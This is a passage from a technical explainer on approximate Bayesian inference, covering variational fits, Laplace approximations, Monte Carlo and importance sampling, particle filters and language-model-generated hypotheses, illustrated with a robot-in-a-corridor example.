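This happens only when the peaks are well separated. After only one "door" reading, a third of the probability lies on cells without doors, and the broad curve fits better, with a KL(q ‖ p) of 0.83 bits against 1.00 for a narrow curve at cell 2. Margossian and Saul found a similar change with a posterior made of two equal bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at −m and m. When m is 1, the best single bell curve under KL(q ‖ p) is centred at zero. When m is 10, a curve centred at zero fits worse than one centred slightly to either side, and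 the best fit is centred on one of the two peaks.

Most variational inference minimises KL(q ‖ p), mainly because KL(p ‖ q) is an average over the posterior, which the system cannot calculate.

### Factorised approximations

A bell curve over many variables also needs a covariance for every pair of them. A factorised (mean-field) approximation omits these covariances by treating the variables as independent. The information lost depends on how strongly the variables are correlated. Suppose a robot has measured its distance from a trolley quite accurately but is unsure where the trolley is. Its beliefs about its own position and the trolley's might form a two-dimensional bell curve in which each position has variance 1 and the correlation is 0.9.

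The factorised fit that minimises KL(q ‖ p) gives each position a variance of 0.19 instead of 1. This is 1 − 0.9², the variance that would remain for one position if the robot knew the other exactly. A wider fit would put more probability on combinations that the posterior almost rules out, such as the robot far to the left and the trolley far to the right. The fit that minimises KL(p ‖ q) gives each position the correct variance of 1, but it makes those combinations quite likely.

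No other factorised fit avoids the problem. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, consider three measures of uncertainty: the variance of each variable, the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix (for a bell curve, one over the variance that remains when all the other variables are known), and the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall volume of the distribution. They prove that if the target is correlated, a factorised approximation can match at most one of the three. For the robot and the trolley the values are:

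| Distribution | Variance of each position | Diagonal of inverse covariance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 5.26 | 0.19 |
| Fit minimising KL(q ‖ p) | 0.19 | 5.26 | 0.036 |
| Fit minimising KL(p ‖ q) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fit with the right determinant | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.19 |

For bell curves, a family of divergences that interpolates between the two KL directions contains one that produces the last row.

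A factorised fit understates the uncertainty of individual variables, so statisticians often call such fits overconfident. It can still overstate the uncertainty of predictions. In the example, the distance between the robot and the trolley, which the robot measured well, has an exact variance of 0.2. The fit with variances of 0.19 gives 0.38, nearly double. The sum of the two positions has an exact variance of 3.8, and the fit again gives 0.38, a tenth of the exact value.

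Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that the same thing happens in linear regression, where the hidden variables are the weights on the inputs. If two inputs always have the same value in the training data, the data determine the sum of their weights well but provide little information about the difference. A factorised fit overstates the uncertainty about the sum, and predictions on similar inputs depend only on the sum. They prove that, averaged over the training inputs, the factorised fit's predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one. In an extreme case with many dimensions, training barely reduced the fit's predictive variance below its value under the prior. For inputs that are equally likely to come from any direction, the fit understates the variance on average, as in the usual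 account. The proof assumes a linear model with known noise and a prior that treats all the weights alike, so it doesn't settle what happens in deep networks. It does offer one explanation for why artificially sharpening an approximate posterior over a deep network's weights often improves predictions.

The size of the error also depends on how it is measured. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that for a correlated bell curve, the factorised fit that minimises KL(q ‖ p) understates both the variances and the entropy. But in one case they describe, the entropy error per variable shrinks towards zero as the number of variables grows, while every variance stays too small by the same factor, so checking only the entropy would miss the error in the variances. *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions* (2025) derives the conditions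 under which factorised fits are accurate for two widely used models, one that finds topics in documents and one that finds overlapping communities in networks.

### When a fit gets the mean and correlations right

All three fits in the table have the right mean. This follows from a result that Margossian and Saul prove: if the posterior is symmetric about a point and the logarithm of its density is concave, minimising KL(q ‖ p) over a family of symmetric distributions recovers the mean exactly. This holds even if the fit is factorised and the posterior isn't, or if the tails have the wrong shape. If the posterior's contours are also ellipses, as a bell curve's are, a fit that allows correlations recovers every correlation exactly.

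They also checked fits to eight distributions, including posteriors from real statistical models, against long sampling runs. In a model of disease rates with 102 hidden variables, the average error in the correlations was 0.017, but the covariances were off by more than five times their true size. The largest average error in the mean, 0.68 on a scale set by the size or spread of each variable, came from a highly asymmetric posterior in a study of schools. Rewriting the model in different variables made the posterior better behaved and cut the error to 0.004. In a small regression, the fit's mean was off with four observations but accurate with none, when the posterior is just the symmetric prior, and with 128, when the posterior is nearly a bell curve.

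*Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* (Margossian, Rankin and Saul, 2025) extends the guarantees to posteriors with heavy tails, as long as they have a single peak, and to posteriors that are symmetric in only some of their variables. The results also hold for a broad class of divergences that includes both directions of KL. The fit matches the covariances only up to a common factor, which may be arbitrarily small or large, so it can have exactly the right mean and correlations and still be far too confident.

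Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk (2026), in *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference*, give a general reason for these results. Suppose that reflecting the posterior about a point m leaves it unchanged, and that reflecting any member of the family gives another member. Then the reflection of the best fit fits equally well. If there is only one best fit, it must be its own reflection, so its mean is m. The argument works for any group of transformations and any statistic that the symmetry determines. When the posterior has two equal, distant peaks, the best fit may not be unique, because a best fit to one peak reflects into an equally good fit to the other, and neither has the right mean.

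### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve with less computation. A program finds the peak of the posterior (the MAP estimate), measures how sharply the log posterior curves there, and uses the bell curve that has the same peak and whose log has the same curvature. Its variance is minus one over the second derivative of the log posterior at the peak.

The engineer's posterior for the sensor's hit rate θ, after 32 "door" readings in 40 trials, was proportional to θ³²(1 − θ)⁸, which peaks at 0.8. The second derivative of its logarithm there is −32/0.8² − 8/0.2² = −250, so the Laplace approximation has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.063. The exact posterior has mean 0.786 and the same standard deviation to three decimal places, so the approximation is good. After only four "door" readings in five trials, the approximation has mean 0.8 and standard deviation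 0.18, while the exact values are 0.71 and 0.16. The approximation also puts 13% of its probability on hit rates above one, which are impossible.

With plenty of data, most posteriors of this kind approach a bell curve, and the error of the Laplace approximation shrinks. But the approximation uses the posterior only at one point, so a second peak elsewhere does not affect it.

### Amortised inference

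Variational inference as described so far requires a new optimisation for each piece of evidence. Amortised inference instead uses one long training run to produce a network that maps any evidence to an approximate posterior in a single pass. This suits a system that has to interpret thousands of observations quickly.

The network may not produce the best member of the family for every input, which adds to any error from the family itself. Suppose the robot's range-finder has a noise variance of 0.1 for plaster walls and 0.4 for glass, each half the time, and the robot's prediction has a variance of 0.4. The exact posterior is a bell curve in both cases. For plaster, the estimate should move 80% of the way from the prediction to the reading and have a variance of 0.08. For glass, it should move 50% of the way and have a variance of 0.2. A network that is too simple to treat the two walls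 differently has to use one rule for both. The rule with the smallest average KL(q ‖ p) moves 68% of the way and gives a variance of 0.114. The robot would be underconfident near plaster and overconfident near glass, although the family contains the exact answer for each. Researchers call this extra error the amortisation gap.

Amortisation can also make KL(p ‖ q) practical to minimise. A simulator draws a hidden value from the prior and then generates evidence from it, so the hidden value in each pair is a sample from the exact posterior for that evidence. Training a network to give high probability to the hidden value in each pair therefore minimises KL(p ‖ q), averaged over the evidence, without calculating the exact posterior.

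A classifier can also be used to compute the posterior. In neural ratio estimation, a network learns to tell real pairs of hidden value and evidence from pairs matched at random. If real and random pairs are equally common in training, the ideal classifier's odds that a pair is real equal the likelihood divided by the probability of the evidence. For cell 2 and a "door" reading, these odds are 0.8/0.24 = 3.33. Multiplying by the prior probability of 0.12 gives 0.40, the exact posterior.

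### Mixtures and normalizing flows

A richer family, such as a mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves), can represent two peaks. For the corridor after one reading, a narrow curve at each door, with weights 0.35 and 0.23, and one broad curve with weight 0.42 would come close to the exact posterior. This mixture takes eight numbers (three means, three standard deviations and two free weights), only one fewer than the nine free probabilities it replaces, but it would still take eight in a corridor of ten thousand cells.

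Mixtures are harder to update, however. Multiplying a mixture of two curves by a likelihood that is also a mixture of two gives a mixture of four, and multiplying by a second such likelihood gives eight. A system that tracks a changing state has to merge or discard curves to limit their number. The KL divergence between mixtures has no general closed-form formula, so programs have to estimate it.

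A normalizing flow starts with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and passes it through a series of invertible transformations, usually neural networks. In one dimension, wherever a transformation stretches distances, the probability density falls by the same factor, so the program can calculate the density exactly at any point. For example, let z = u + 3 tanh(10u), where u follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Near zero, the transformation stretches distances 31 times, which lowers the density from 0.40 to 0.013. Most of the probability is in two peaks near −3.4 and 3.4, where the density is about 0.35. A little probability remains between them because a smooth, invertible transformation cannot split the line into separate pieces.

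### How overconfident are learned posteriors?

Estimated posteriors can be overconfident even with a flexible family and a training method that favours broad fits. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested for this on seven scientific problems in which a simulator can generate data but nobody can calculate the likelihood. The problems included an epidemic, a population of predators and prey, and colliding black holes, and the training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each estimated posterior, the researchers found the smallest region holding, say, 95% of the probability, and counted how often it contained the true value. If this happens less than 95% of the time, the posteriors are overconfident.

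Every method they tested was overconfident on at least one problem, usually more so with few simulations, though large training sets did not guarantee good results. One of these methods, neural posterior estimation, fits a normalizing flow by minimising KL(p ‖ q), so the direction of the KL divergence can't be the only cause of overconfidence. Training on a finite set of simulations also leaves uncertainty about the network itself, which the network's posterior does not include. Consistent with this explanation, averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks gave better coverage on average than using one network, although the ensembles were sometimes still overconfident. Amortised methods tended to be less overconfident than methods that fit one posterior at a time. Checking them also took much less processor time, about 200 days against 2,800, because a trained network can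 be run on new simulations without retraining.

Coverage is a limited test, because a method that ignores the evidence and always returns the prior passes it perfectly, and good coverage on average doesn't guarantee that any particular posterior is right. Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should still prefer posteriors that are too wide, since wrongly ruling out a true value can misdirect research, which does more harm than failing to rule out a false one. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) restates the argument and adds that perfect approximations can't be achieved. The argument is weaker for a robot that has to move, since a belief that is too wide can also lead to bad decisions. In *AI for Science* (2023), Gilles Louppe, one of Hermans's colleagues, describes balanced neural ratio estimation, a modified training method that tends to produce wider posteriors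 than the standard classifier does.

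## How do samples stand for a distribution, and how many are needed?

Unlike a parametric summary, a set of samples doesn't require choosing a family of distributions, and a large enough set approximates a posterior of any shape.

A system can answer a question from samples by working out the answer for each sample and taking the average, called a Monte Carlo estimate. The ten draws listed earlier for the corridor after one "door" reading were 2, 8, 2, 5, 2, 8, 1, 2, 8 and 7. Seven of them are at doors, so the estimated probability of another "door" reading is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, compared with the exact value of 0.567.

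### Why the error falls with the square root of the number of samples

Let σ² be the variance of the answer from one sample to the next. The variances of independent samples add, so the sum of N answers has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the average has variance σ²/N and a typical error of σ/√N. In the corridor the answer is 0.8 at a door and 0.1 elsewhere, so σ is 0.33. The typical error is 0.10 with ten samples and 0.01 with a thousand. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many samples.

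The number of hidden variables doesn't appear in this formula. A grid with ten points along each dimension needs 10ᵈ points in d dimensions, but a thousand independent samples give the same accuracy in two dimensions as in two million, if σ is the same. Caflisch (1998), in *Monte Carlo and quasi-Monte Carlo methods*, calls the method very robust but slow for this reason. Monte Carlo is a poor choice for easy problems. The lecture slides *Markov chain Monte Carlo* estimate π by scattering random points over a square and counting those that fall inside a quarter circle. Twelve points give 3.3333 and ten million give 3.1418, while an ordinary numerical integration gets six decimal places right with 108 evaluations.

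The number of samples needed depends more on the question than on the number of possibilities. Bengio (2013, *Deep Learning of Representations*) imagines ten people seen through haze, each of whom could be any of a hundred individuals dressed in any of 32 ways. Even if only 1% of the combinations make sense together, about 10³³ remain. No system could list them all, but if most lead to the same decision, a few samples may be enough to make it. Some agents act on a single sample, a strategy called Thompson sampling, and some researchers think that people and neurons also draw samples.

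However, a small set of samples can easily miss a value that matters. Cell 8 has probability 0.267, so the chance that N samples all miss it is 0.733ᴺ, which is 21% for five samples and 4.5% for ten. Cell 9 has probability 0.033, so 71% of ten-sample sets miss it, and a 95% chance of including it requires about 90 samples.

### Why samples are hard to get

We could draw from the corridor posterior because we had already computed it, but a system usually doesn't know the total that Bayes' rule divides by. Dagum and Luby proved that estimating a network's posterior probabilities with an error below 0.5 is NP-hard. A modest number of samples would give such an estimate, so no method can sample quickly from the posterior of every network unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised solutions.

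The simplest method is rejection sampling. The system draws a cell from the prior, simulates a sensor reading there, and keeps the cell only if the simulated reading matches the real one. The cells it keeps are exact, independent samples from the posterior. After one "door" reading, it keeps about 24% of its draws, because the model gives that reading a probability of 0.24. But with ten independent pieces of evidence of that probability, it would keep only about one draw in 1.6 million.

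### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps every draw and gives each one a weight. The system follows three steps:

1. Draw N values from a proposal, a distribution that is easy to sample from.
2. Give each value a weight equal to its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by its probability under the proposal.
3. Divide the weights by their total and use them in place of equal shares when averaging.

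If the proposal is the prior, the prior cancels and the weight is the likelihood. Suppose ten draws from the corridor prior are 4, 2, 9, 1, 8, 5, 3, 6, 1 and 10. The draws at cells 2 and 8 each get a weight of 0.8 and the other eight each get 0.1, for a total of 2.4. Dividing by the total gives cells 2 and 8 an estimated probability of 0.33 each, compared with exact values of 0.40 and 0.267.

The weighted set is less informative than ten equally weighted samples because two draws have two-thirds of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 2.4² / 1.36 ≈ 4.2. It would be 10 if all the weights were equal and close to 1 if a single draw had nearly all the weight.

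A good proposal can make a hard problem easy, but Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can give infinite variance. This happens, for example, when the target and proposal are bell curves with the same centre and the proposal has half the target's variance or less, because the rare draws in the tails then get enormous weights. Small mismatches also compound across dimensions. If the proposal is 20% wider than the target in one dimension, the effective sample size is 95% of the number drawn, but if it is 20% wider in each of 100 dimensions, the effective sample size is only 0.75%. The error still falls as one over the square root of N, according to the lecture slides *Monte Carlo methods*, but the constant multiplying it grows rapidly with the number of dimensions.

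### How many weighted samples are enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, gave a general answer. Let L be the KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) from the posterior p to the proposal q, in natural logarithms. They proved that about eᴸ samples are both sufficient and necessary if the logarithm of p/q usually stays close to L, its average over the posterior. More precisely, with eᴸ⁺ᵗ samples the expected error is at most a constant times

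e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log p/q > L + t/2)

where the probability P is taken under the posterior. With eᴸ⁻ᵗ samples, the estimate is likely to be badly wrong for at least one question. The question can be as simple as the average of the number 1, which should come out as 1. The weights average far less than that until the sample includes some of the rare values that make up most of the posterior.

In one of their examples, the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin. The fair coin gives 65 or more heads in fewer than two of every thousand sets of tosses, compared with almost nine in ten for the biased coin. Their formula gives a threshold of about 3,700 sets, uncertain by a factor of about 50 either way because the logarithm of the ratio between the target and proposal probabilities varies from set to set. A calculation based on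 the variance of the weights gives about 2.8 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the difference to a few very large weights, which dominate the variance but are dampened by the logarithm in the KL divergence.

In the corridor, L is 0.51 after one "door" reading, and eᴸ is 5/3. If 20 robots in 20 separate corridors each have one "door" reading, and a system samples all 20 positions together, the divergences add, so the threshold is (5/3)²⁰, or about 27,000. For 200 robots it is about 10⁴⁴. The system could avoid this by sampling each corridor separately, but only because it knows that the corridors are independent.

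A system that doesn't know its posterior can't calculate L, and it can't always tell from the weights whether it has enough samples. In the coin example, Chatterjee and Diaconis drew as many as a million sets, and the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even where the real error was large. Until a rare, heavily weighted value turns up, all the observed weights are close to zero and similar to one another. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs, and sampling until it falls below, say, 0.01. Their check can also fail. If the proposal gives a million values equal probability and the posterior puts half its probability on just one of them, nearly every sample of a thousand draws misses that value. All the weights are then equal, so the largest share and the effective sample size both take their best possible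 values.

### Markov chain methods

Markov chain Monte Carlo moves a single sample by small random steps so that, in the long run, it visits values in proportion to their posterior probability. The Metropolis–Hastings method proposes a move and compares the posterior at the new and old values. If proposals in both directions are equally likely, the chain accepts the move with probability min(1, p(new)/p(old)) and otherwise stays where it is. The posterior's unknown normalizing constant cancels in this ratio.

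In the corridor, a chain might propose moving one cell left or right with equal probability. From cell 3 it always accepts a move to cell 2, but from cell 2 it accepts a move to cell 3 only with probability 0.05/0.40 = 0.125. Over a long run it spends 40% of its time at cell 2 and 26.7% at cell 8.

A chain that starts at cell 2 takes 174 steps on average to reach cell 8. After a second "door" reading, which makes the cells between the doors less likely, it takes about 1,000 steps, and after a third about 7,700. Stronger evidence therefore makes the posterior harder to sample. Bengio describes the same effect in learned models, where a chain moves easily between peaks while the model is poor and blurry, then slows down as the model sharpens. With ten cells, longer jumps solve the problem, because a chain that picked any cell at random would soon try cell 8, but in a space with many dimensions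 almost every long jump ends somewhere improbable.

Gibbs sampling changes one variable at a time, drawing it from its exact distribution given the current values of all the others. In the robot and trolley example, each position had variance 1 and their correlation was 0.9. If the trolley is at y, the robot's position follows a bell curve with mean 0.9y and variance 0.19. The sampler draws the robot's position x from this curve, then draws the trolley's position from a bell curve with mean 0.9x and variance 0.19, and repeats. Each draw has the same small variance as the factorised fit in the previous section, but its mean shifts with the other position, so over time the samples reproduce the full variance of 1 and the correlation.

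Successive samples resemble each other, and this is measured by the autocorrelation, the correlation between samples a given number of steps apart. Here the autocorrelation is 0.81 for successive values of x, so 1,000 rounds estimate the average position about as well as 105 independent samples. If the correlation between the robot and the trolley were 0.99, 1,000 rounds would do only about as well as ten independent samples.

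Langevin sampling moves all the variables at once:

x′ = x + ε ∇log p(x) + √(2ε) ξ

The gradient of the log posterior, ∇log p(x), points towards higher probability and doesn't depend on the unknown total. The step size ε is small, and ξ is fresh noise from a standard bell curve. Without the noise, the chain would climb to the nearest peak and stop. For a bell curve of variance 1 and ε = 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and adds noise of variance 0.2, so the chain's variance settles at about 1.05, which is 5% too large. A smaller ε reduces this error but makes successive samples more alike. A Metropolis–Hastings accept-or-reject step can remove the error.

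Both methods are slow to move between separate peaks, because a chain may have to make many unlikely moves in a row to cross the improbable values between them. One remedy is tempering, which runs the chain on a flattened version of the posterior and gradually restores the original. For example, replacing each corridor probability with its square root cuts the average number of steps needed to get from cell 2 to cell 8 from 174 to 85. Bengio wrote in 2013 that tempering had not yet produced convincing gains in training deep networks.

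### The particle filter

A particle filter represents the belief state by a set of samples, called particles, and updates them as the robot moves and senses. We can update the ten draws above for the robot's next step, in which it rolls three cells to the left and its bumper gives no signal.

1. *Move.* The filter moves each particle according to the model. The five particles at cells 1 and 2 hit the left-hand wall. The three at cell 8 go to cell 5, the one at cell 5 goes to cell 2, and the one at cell 7 goes to cell 4.
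2. *Weigh.* It multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of the new evidence. A silent bumper is impossible at the wall, so five particles get weight 0 and the other five keep equal weights. The estimate for cell 5 is now 0.6, compared with the exact 0.533.
3. *Resample.* It draws ten new particles from the weighted set, for example six at cell 5, two at cell 2 and two at cell 4, and gives them equal weights.

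The amount of computation depends on the number of particles, not on the length of the corridor, and the method works for any motion and sensor model that a program can simulate and evaluate. Resampling keeps the filter from using computation on particles with almost no weight, but *Filtered Markovian Projection* (2025) notes that it also makes the particles dependent on one another and introduces bias. Many filters therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as half the number of particles.

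The filter can't recover a possibility that no particle represents. Suppose it starts with five particles at cells 2, 2, 1, 5 and 2, which is one of the 21% of cases where no particle starts at cell 8. After the silent bumper, only the particle from cell 5 survives, now at cell 2. The filter gives cell 2 a probability of 1, while the exact value is 0.10, and gives a probability of 0 to cell 5, where the robot most likely is. Resampling only copies the surviving particle. About 3% of the time, all five particles start in cells 1 to 3, so every weight is zero and the weights can't be normalised. Roboticists often scatter a few random particles over the map at every step so that the filter can locate the robot again after losing track of it.

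### Why particle filters collapse in high dimension

Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, studied the much larger problem of weather forecasting, where the hidden state is the whole atmosphere. They simulated a single update in which each component of the state had a bell-curve prior of variance 1 and one measurement with noise of variance 1. As they raised the number of components from 10 to 50 to 100, they also raised the number of particles from 316 to 100,000. The largest weight still moved towards 1, leaving one particle with nearly all the weight. Noise with much heavier tails slowed this collapse but did not prevent it.

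The logarithm of a particle's weight is a sum with one term per measurement, so the differences between particles grow with the square root of the number of measurements. With 100 components, the weights of two randomly chosen particles typically differ by a factor of millions. Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, gives an approximate formula for a nearly collapsed filter with N particles:

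E(1/w_max) ≈ 1 + √(2 ln N) / τ

Here w_max is the largest weight and τ² is the variance of the log likelihood across particles. N has to grow roughly as e^(τ²/2) to keep w_max from rising. In the simulated example, τ² grows in proportion to the dimension, at 2.5 per component. If the components depend strongly on one another, τ² grows more slowly and the filter behaves as though it had fewer dimensions.

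*Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) found that this example needs at least 10¹¹ particles for 200 components. Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold is higher, at 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The gap may exist because success for the filter is defined more loosely than accuracy for averages in general.

Resampling doesn't help, since it starts from weights that have already collapsed. Snyder analyses a better proposal, which does help because it uses the new measurement to decide where each particle moves, rather than only to weigh it afterwards. If the previous state and the random motion each contribute half of the prior variance, this lowers τ² from 2.5 to 0.5 per component. The same number of particles can then handle about five times as many dimensions, but the number needed still grows exponentially with dimension.

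Other remedies add assumptions. *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?* (2013) considers models in which distant parts of the state are nearly independent, as distant regions of the atmosphere might be. It weighs each region by nearby measurements, much as a system could treat the 20 corridors separately. The ensemble Kalman filter keeps a set of samples but updates them as if the posterior were a bell curve. According to Bengtsson and colleagues, extensions of the Kalman filter work efficiently for bell-curve systems with over a million degrees of freedom. However, the ensemble filter has the same difficulty with separate peaks as a bell curve.

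### Samples of a network's weights

Samples can also represent uncertainty about the weights of a neural network. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017. A deep ensemble is several networks of the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. The average of their outputs approximates the posterior predictive, and the spread shows how uncertain the weights are. If five networks all give a 70% chance of rain, the uncertainty is about the weather, but if their outputs range from 30% to 99%, the training data do not determine what the networks should predict.

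An ensemble is closer to a set of equally weighted point estimates than to a set of true posterior samples, because training moves each network towards a good fit and doesn't visit parameter settings in proportion to their probability. An ensemble can still be better than a single network, as Hermans and colleagues found when they averaged five estimated posteriors.

Dropout produces many related networks from one training run. At every training step, a program switches off each hidden unit with probability one half. Bengio compares the result to an average over exponentially many networks that share weights, one for each pattern of missing units. Normally the program then uses all the units at once, with the weights halved, to give a single prediction. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving the random switching on and treating the predictions from repeated passes as samples.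 This takes little computation, but the random patterns stay just as varied as the training data grows, while a posterior over weights narrows.

### Diffusion models as samplers

A diffusion model learns to sample from a distribution known only through examples. Each example is mixed with varying amounts of noise, from a little to so much that nothing recognisable remains, and a network is trained to estimate the clean original. This estimate gives the slope of the log density of the noisy values, which equals the expected clean value minus the noisy value, divided by the noise variance. Bengio describes an early form of this idea, in which networks trained to remove noise supplied the slope for Langevin sampling. To generate a sample, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and takes many steps using this slope, gradually lowering the noise level.

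The changing noise level helps samples reach separate peaks, as tempering does. If the only possible positions are the two doors, with probabilities of 0.6 for cell 2 and 0.4 for cell 8, noise of standard deviation 3 or more blurs the distribution into a single peak, and a sample can move freely between the doors. A sample at position 4.4 has an expected clean value of 3.9 when the noise has standard deviation 3, but 2.1 when it has standard deviation 1. The sample therefore settles at one door as the noise falls, and over many runs about 60% of samples should end at cell 2.

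If the network also receives the evidence as an input, its outputs are samples from an approximate posterior. The training pairs can come from a simulator, as in amortised inference. Each run starts from fresh noise, so the samples are independent, unlike those of a Markov chain. But each sample takes many passes through the network, and the network's errors carry over into the samples. Drawing more samples does not remove these errors.

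### Language models that propose hypotheses

In all these methods, someone has to specify the generative model first. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) has a language model write it instead. A user describes a problem in ordinary words and supplies data. The language model writes many candidate models in Stan, a programming language for statistics, and a program carries out inference in each one. The final posterior is an average of the models' posteriors, weighted by the probability each model gives to the data, which is the quantity that was 0.24 in the corridor.

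This is importance sampling with the language model as the prior. A candidate's posterior probability is proportional to the probability that the language model writes it times the probability that the candidate gives to the data. Because the candidates come from the language model, the first factor cancels in the importance weights, so the method doesn't need to compute it.

One test used 22 days of weather, with rain on eight days, including the last three. Llama 3.3, an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters, wrote 1,024 candidate models, of which 960 worked. Some treated the days as independent and predicted rain with a probability near 8/22, while others allowed for runs of wet days. The unweighted average gave a 0.573 probability of rain the next day. The weighted average gave 0.793, mostly because of one candidate that captured dependence over several days. In a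 test about the density of gold along a rod, only 71 of 16,384 candidates worked on the larger dataset, and one got almost all the weight, but the weighted average was still clearly better than the unweighted one. Weighting brought no obvious benefit for opinion polls and city temperatures.

Domke shows that the number of candidates needed for a given accuracy grows with the chi-squared divergence between the posterior over models and the language model's prior, which measures the variance of the weights. A language model that rarely writes the models that best fit the data therefore needs to generate very many candidates.

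The weight also concentrates on one candidate because Bayesian weights multiply over data points. A model that makes each of 20 observations 20% more probable than a rival does gets 38 times the rival's weight. This makes sense if one of the candidates is true, but the candidates a language model generates are probably all somewhat wrong. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces these weights with ones chosen by stacking, which finds the mixture that best predicts each observation from all the others. The paper's version also penalises weights that are far from the original ones.

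Both methods were tested on losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires in American counties, with 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. A language model wrote 250 candidates for each task.

| Task | Largest original weight | Largest stacking weights | Test score, original | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
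| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

The scores are log probabilities, so higher is better, and the two methods score almost the same. Stacking raises the effective sample size from about 1 to between 1.6 and 1.9, so the forecasts still depend on about two candidates. Bhide and colleagues say their experiments don't establish that the new weights reflect the true uncertainty.

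The particles in *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) are hypotheses written in plain English, such as "the label is 1 if the digits add up to an even number". One language model uses a hypothesis to make predictions, and another rewrites it after seeing the errors. The method builds on an earlier one that keeps only one hypothesis and accepts every rewrite, so a bad rewrite can permanently replace a good rule.

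The method has two versions, each run with ten particles. One treats each rewrite of a hypothesis as a Metropolis–Hastings proposal and accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the old and new hypotheses fit a batch of data. The exact acceptance rule also requires the probability that the language model would write each hypothesis, which the method can't calculate, so it samples from an approximation to the posterior. The other version works like a particle filter. It weights hypotheses by their fit to recent data, resamples when the effective sample size falls below five, and has the language model vary the copies.

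On the digit-sum rule, the particle-filter version got every test example right in all three repeats. A single run of the earlier method averaged 87.2%, and an unweighted vote of five such runs got only 67.2%, because wrong rules outvoted the right one. The Metropolis–Hastings version got 90.6%. In a separate comparison, accepting every rewrite cut that version's accuracy from 97.2% to 75.0%. When fitting a quadratic curve, a single run had an average squared error of 74.77, compared with 3.10 for the particle-filter version. On the easiest of the seven tasks, separating two clusters of points, the unweighted vote got 99.2%, slightly better than the 98.3% for both new versions. The tasks were small and artificial, and Zhang and colleagues used only one language model. The new methods took about 15 times as long as a single run.

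Disagreement among the particles also served as a measure of uncertainty. On the digit-sum rule, the Metropolis–Hastings particles disagreed on 29, 30 and 3 of the 60 test examples in the three repeats, while the particle-filter particles all agreed on the correct answer for every example. But particles can also agree on a wrong answer, because resampling can fill the set with near copies of one hypothesis.

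## When is a single best guess enough?

A single best guess takes the least memory of the four representations, and for some purposes it loses nothing. How much it loses depends on how the system uses the guess and whether the system has to revise it later.

### The best guess depends on the cost of errors

To choose a point estimate, statisticians specify a loss function, which measures how bad each guess would be for each possible true value. The best guess is the one with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. If every wrong guess has the same loss, the best guess is the MAP estimate. If the loss is proportional to the distance between the guess and the truth, it is the posterior median. If the loss is proportional to the squared distance, it is the posterior mean.

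For the corridor robot after one "door" reading, these rules give different answers:

| Guess | Probability of being wrong | Expected distance | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 0.60 | 2.75 | 15.5 |
| Cell 3 | 0.95 | 2.65 | 11.2 |
| Cell 4 | 0.95 | 2.65 | 8.9 |
| Cell 5 | 0.95 | 2.75 | 8.6 |
| Cell 8 | 0.73 | 3.55 | 19.7 |

Cell 2 is the MAP estimate. Cells 3 and 4 tie for the shortest expected distance because exactly half of the probability lies in cells 1 to 3. A guess that moves right gets closer to everything on its right and further from everything on its left, so the best position has equal probability on both sides. The expected squared distance equals the posterior variance plus the squared distance from the guess to the mean, so it is lowest at the mean, 4.65, and cell 5 is the nearest cell.

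Errors in one direction may also be worse than errors in the other. Suppose the penalty is three points for each cell the guess is too low and one point for each cell it is too high. The best guess is then the point with three-quarters of the probability below it, which is cell 8.

None of these guesses reproduces the forecast from the exact posterior, which gives a 0.567 probability of another "door" reading from the same spot. A guess of any single cell gives either 0.8 or 0.1.

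If the hidden variable is continuous, every exact guess is wrong with probability one, so the rule for the MAP estimate needs a tolerance. The loss is 0 if the guess is within a small distance of the truth and 1 otherwise. As the tolerance shrinks, the best guess does not always approach the peak of the posterior, although textbook accounts such as *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) say it does. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (Bassett and Deride, 2016) gives a counterexample. Its posterior has a sharp peak of height 1 at zero and infinitely many flat-topped bumps, which get narrower further out and whose heights approach 1 without reaching it. For any small tolerance, some bump holds more probability within that tolerance than the sharp peak does, so the best guess moves further from the peak as the tolerance shrinks. This posterior is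 contrived, and Bassett and Deride give a condition on the posterior's shape that rules out such cases.

### The peak depends on the scale

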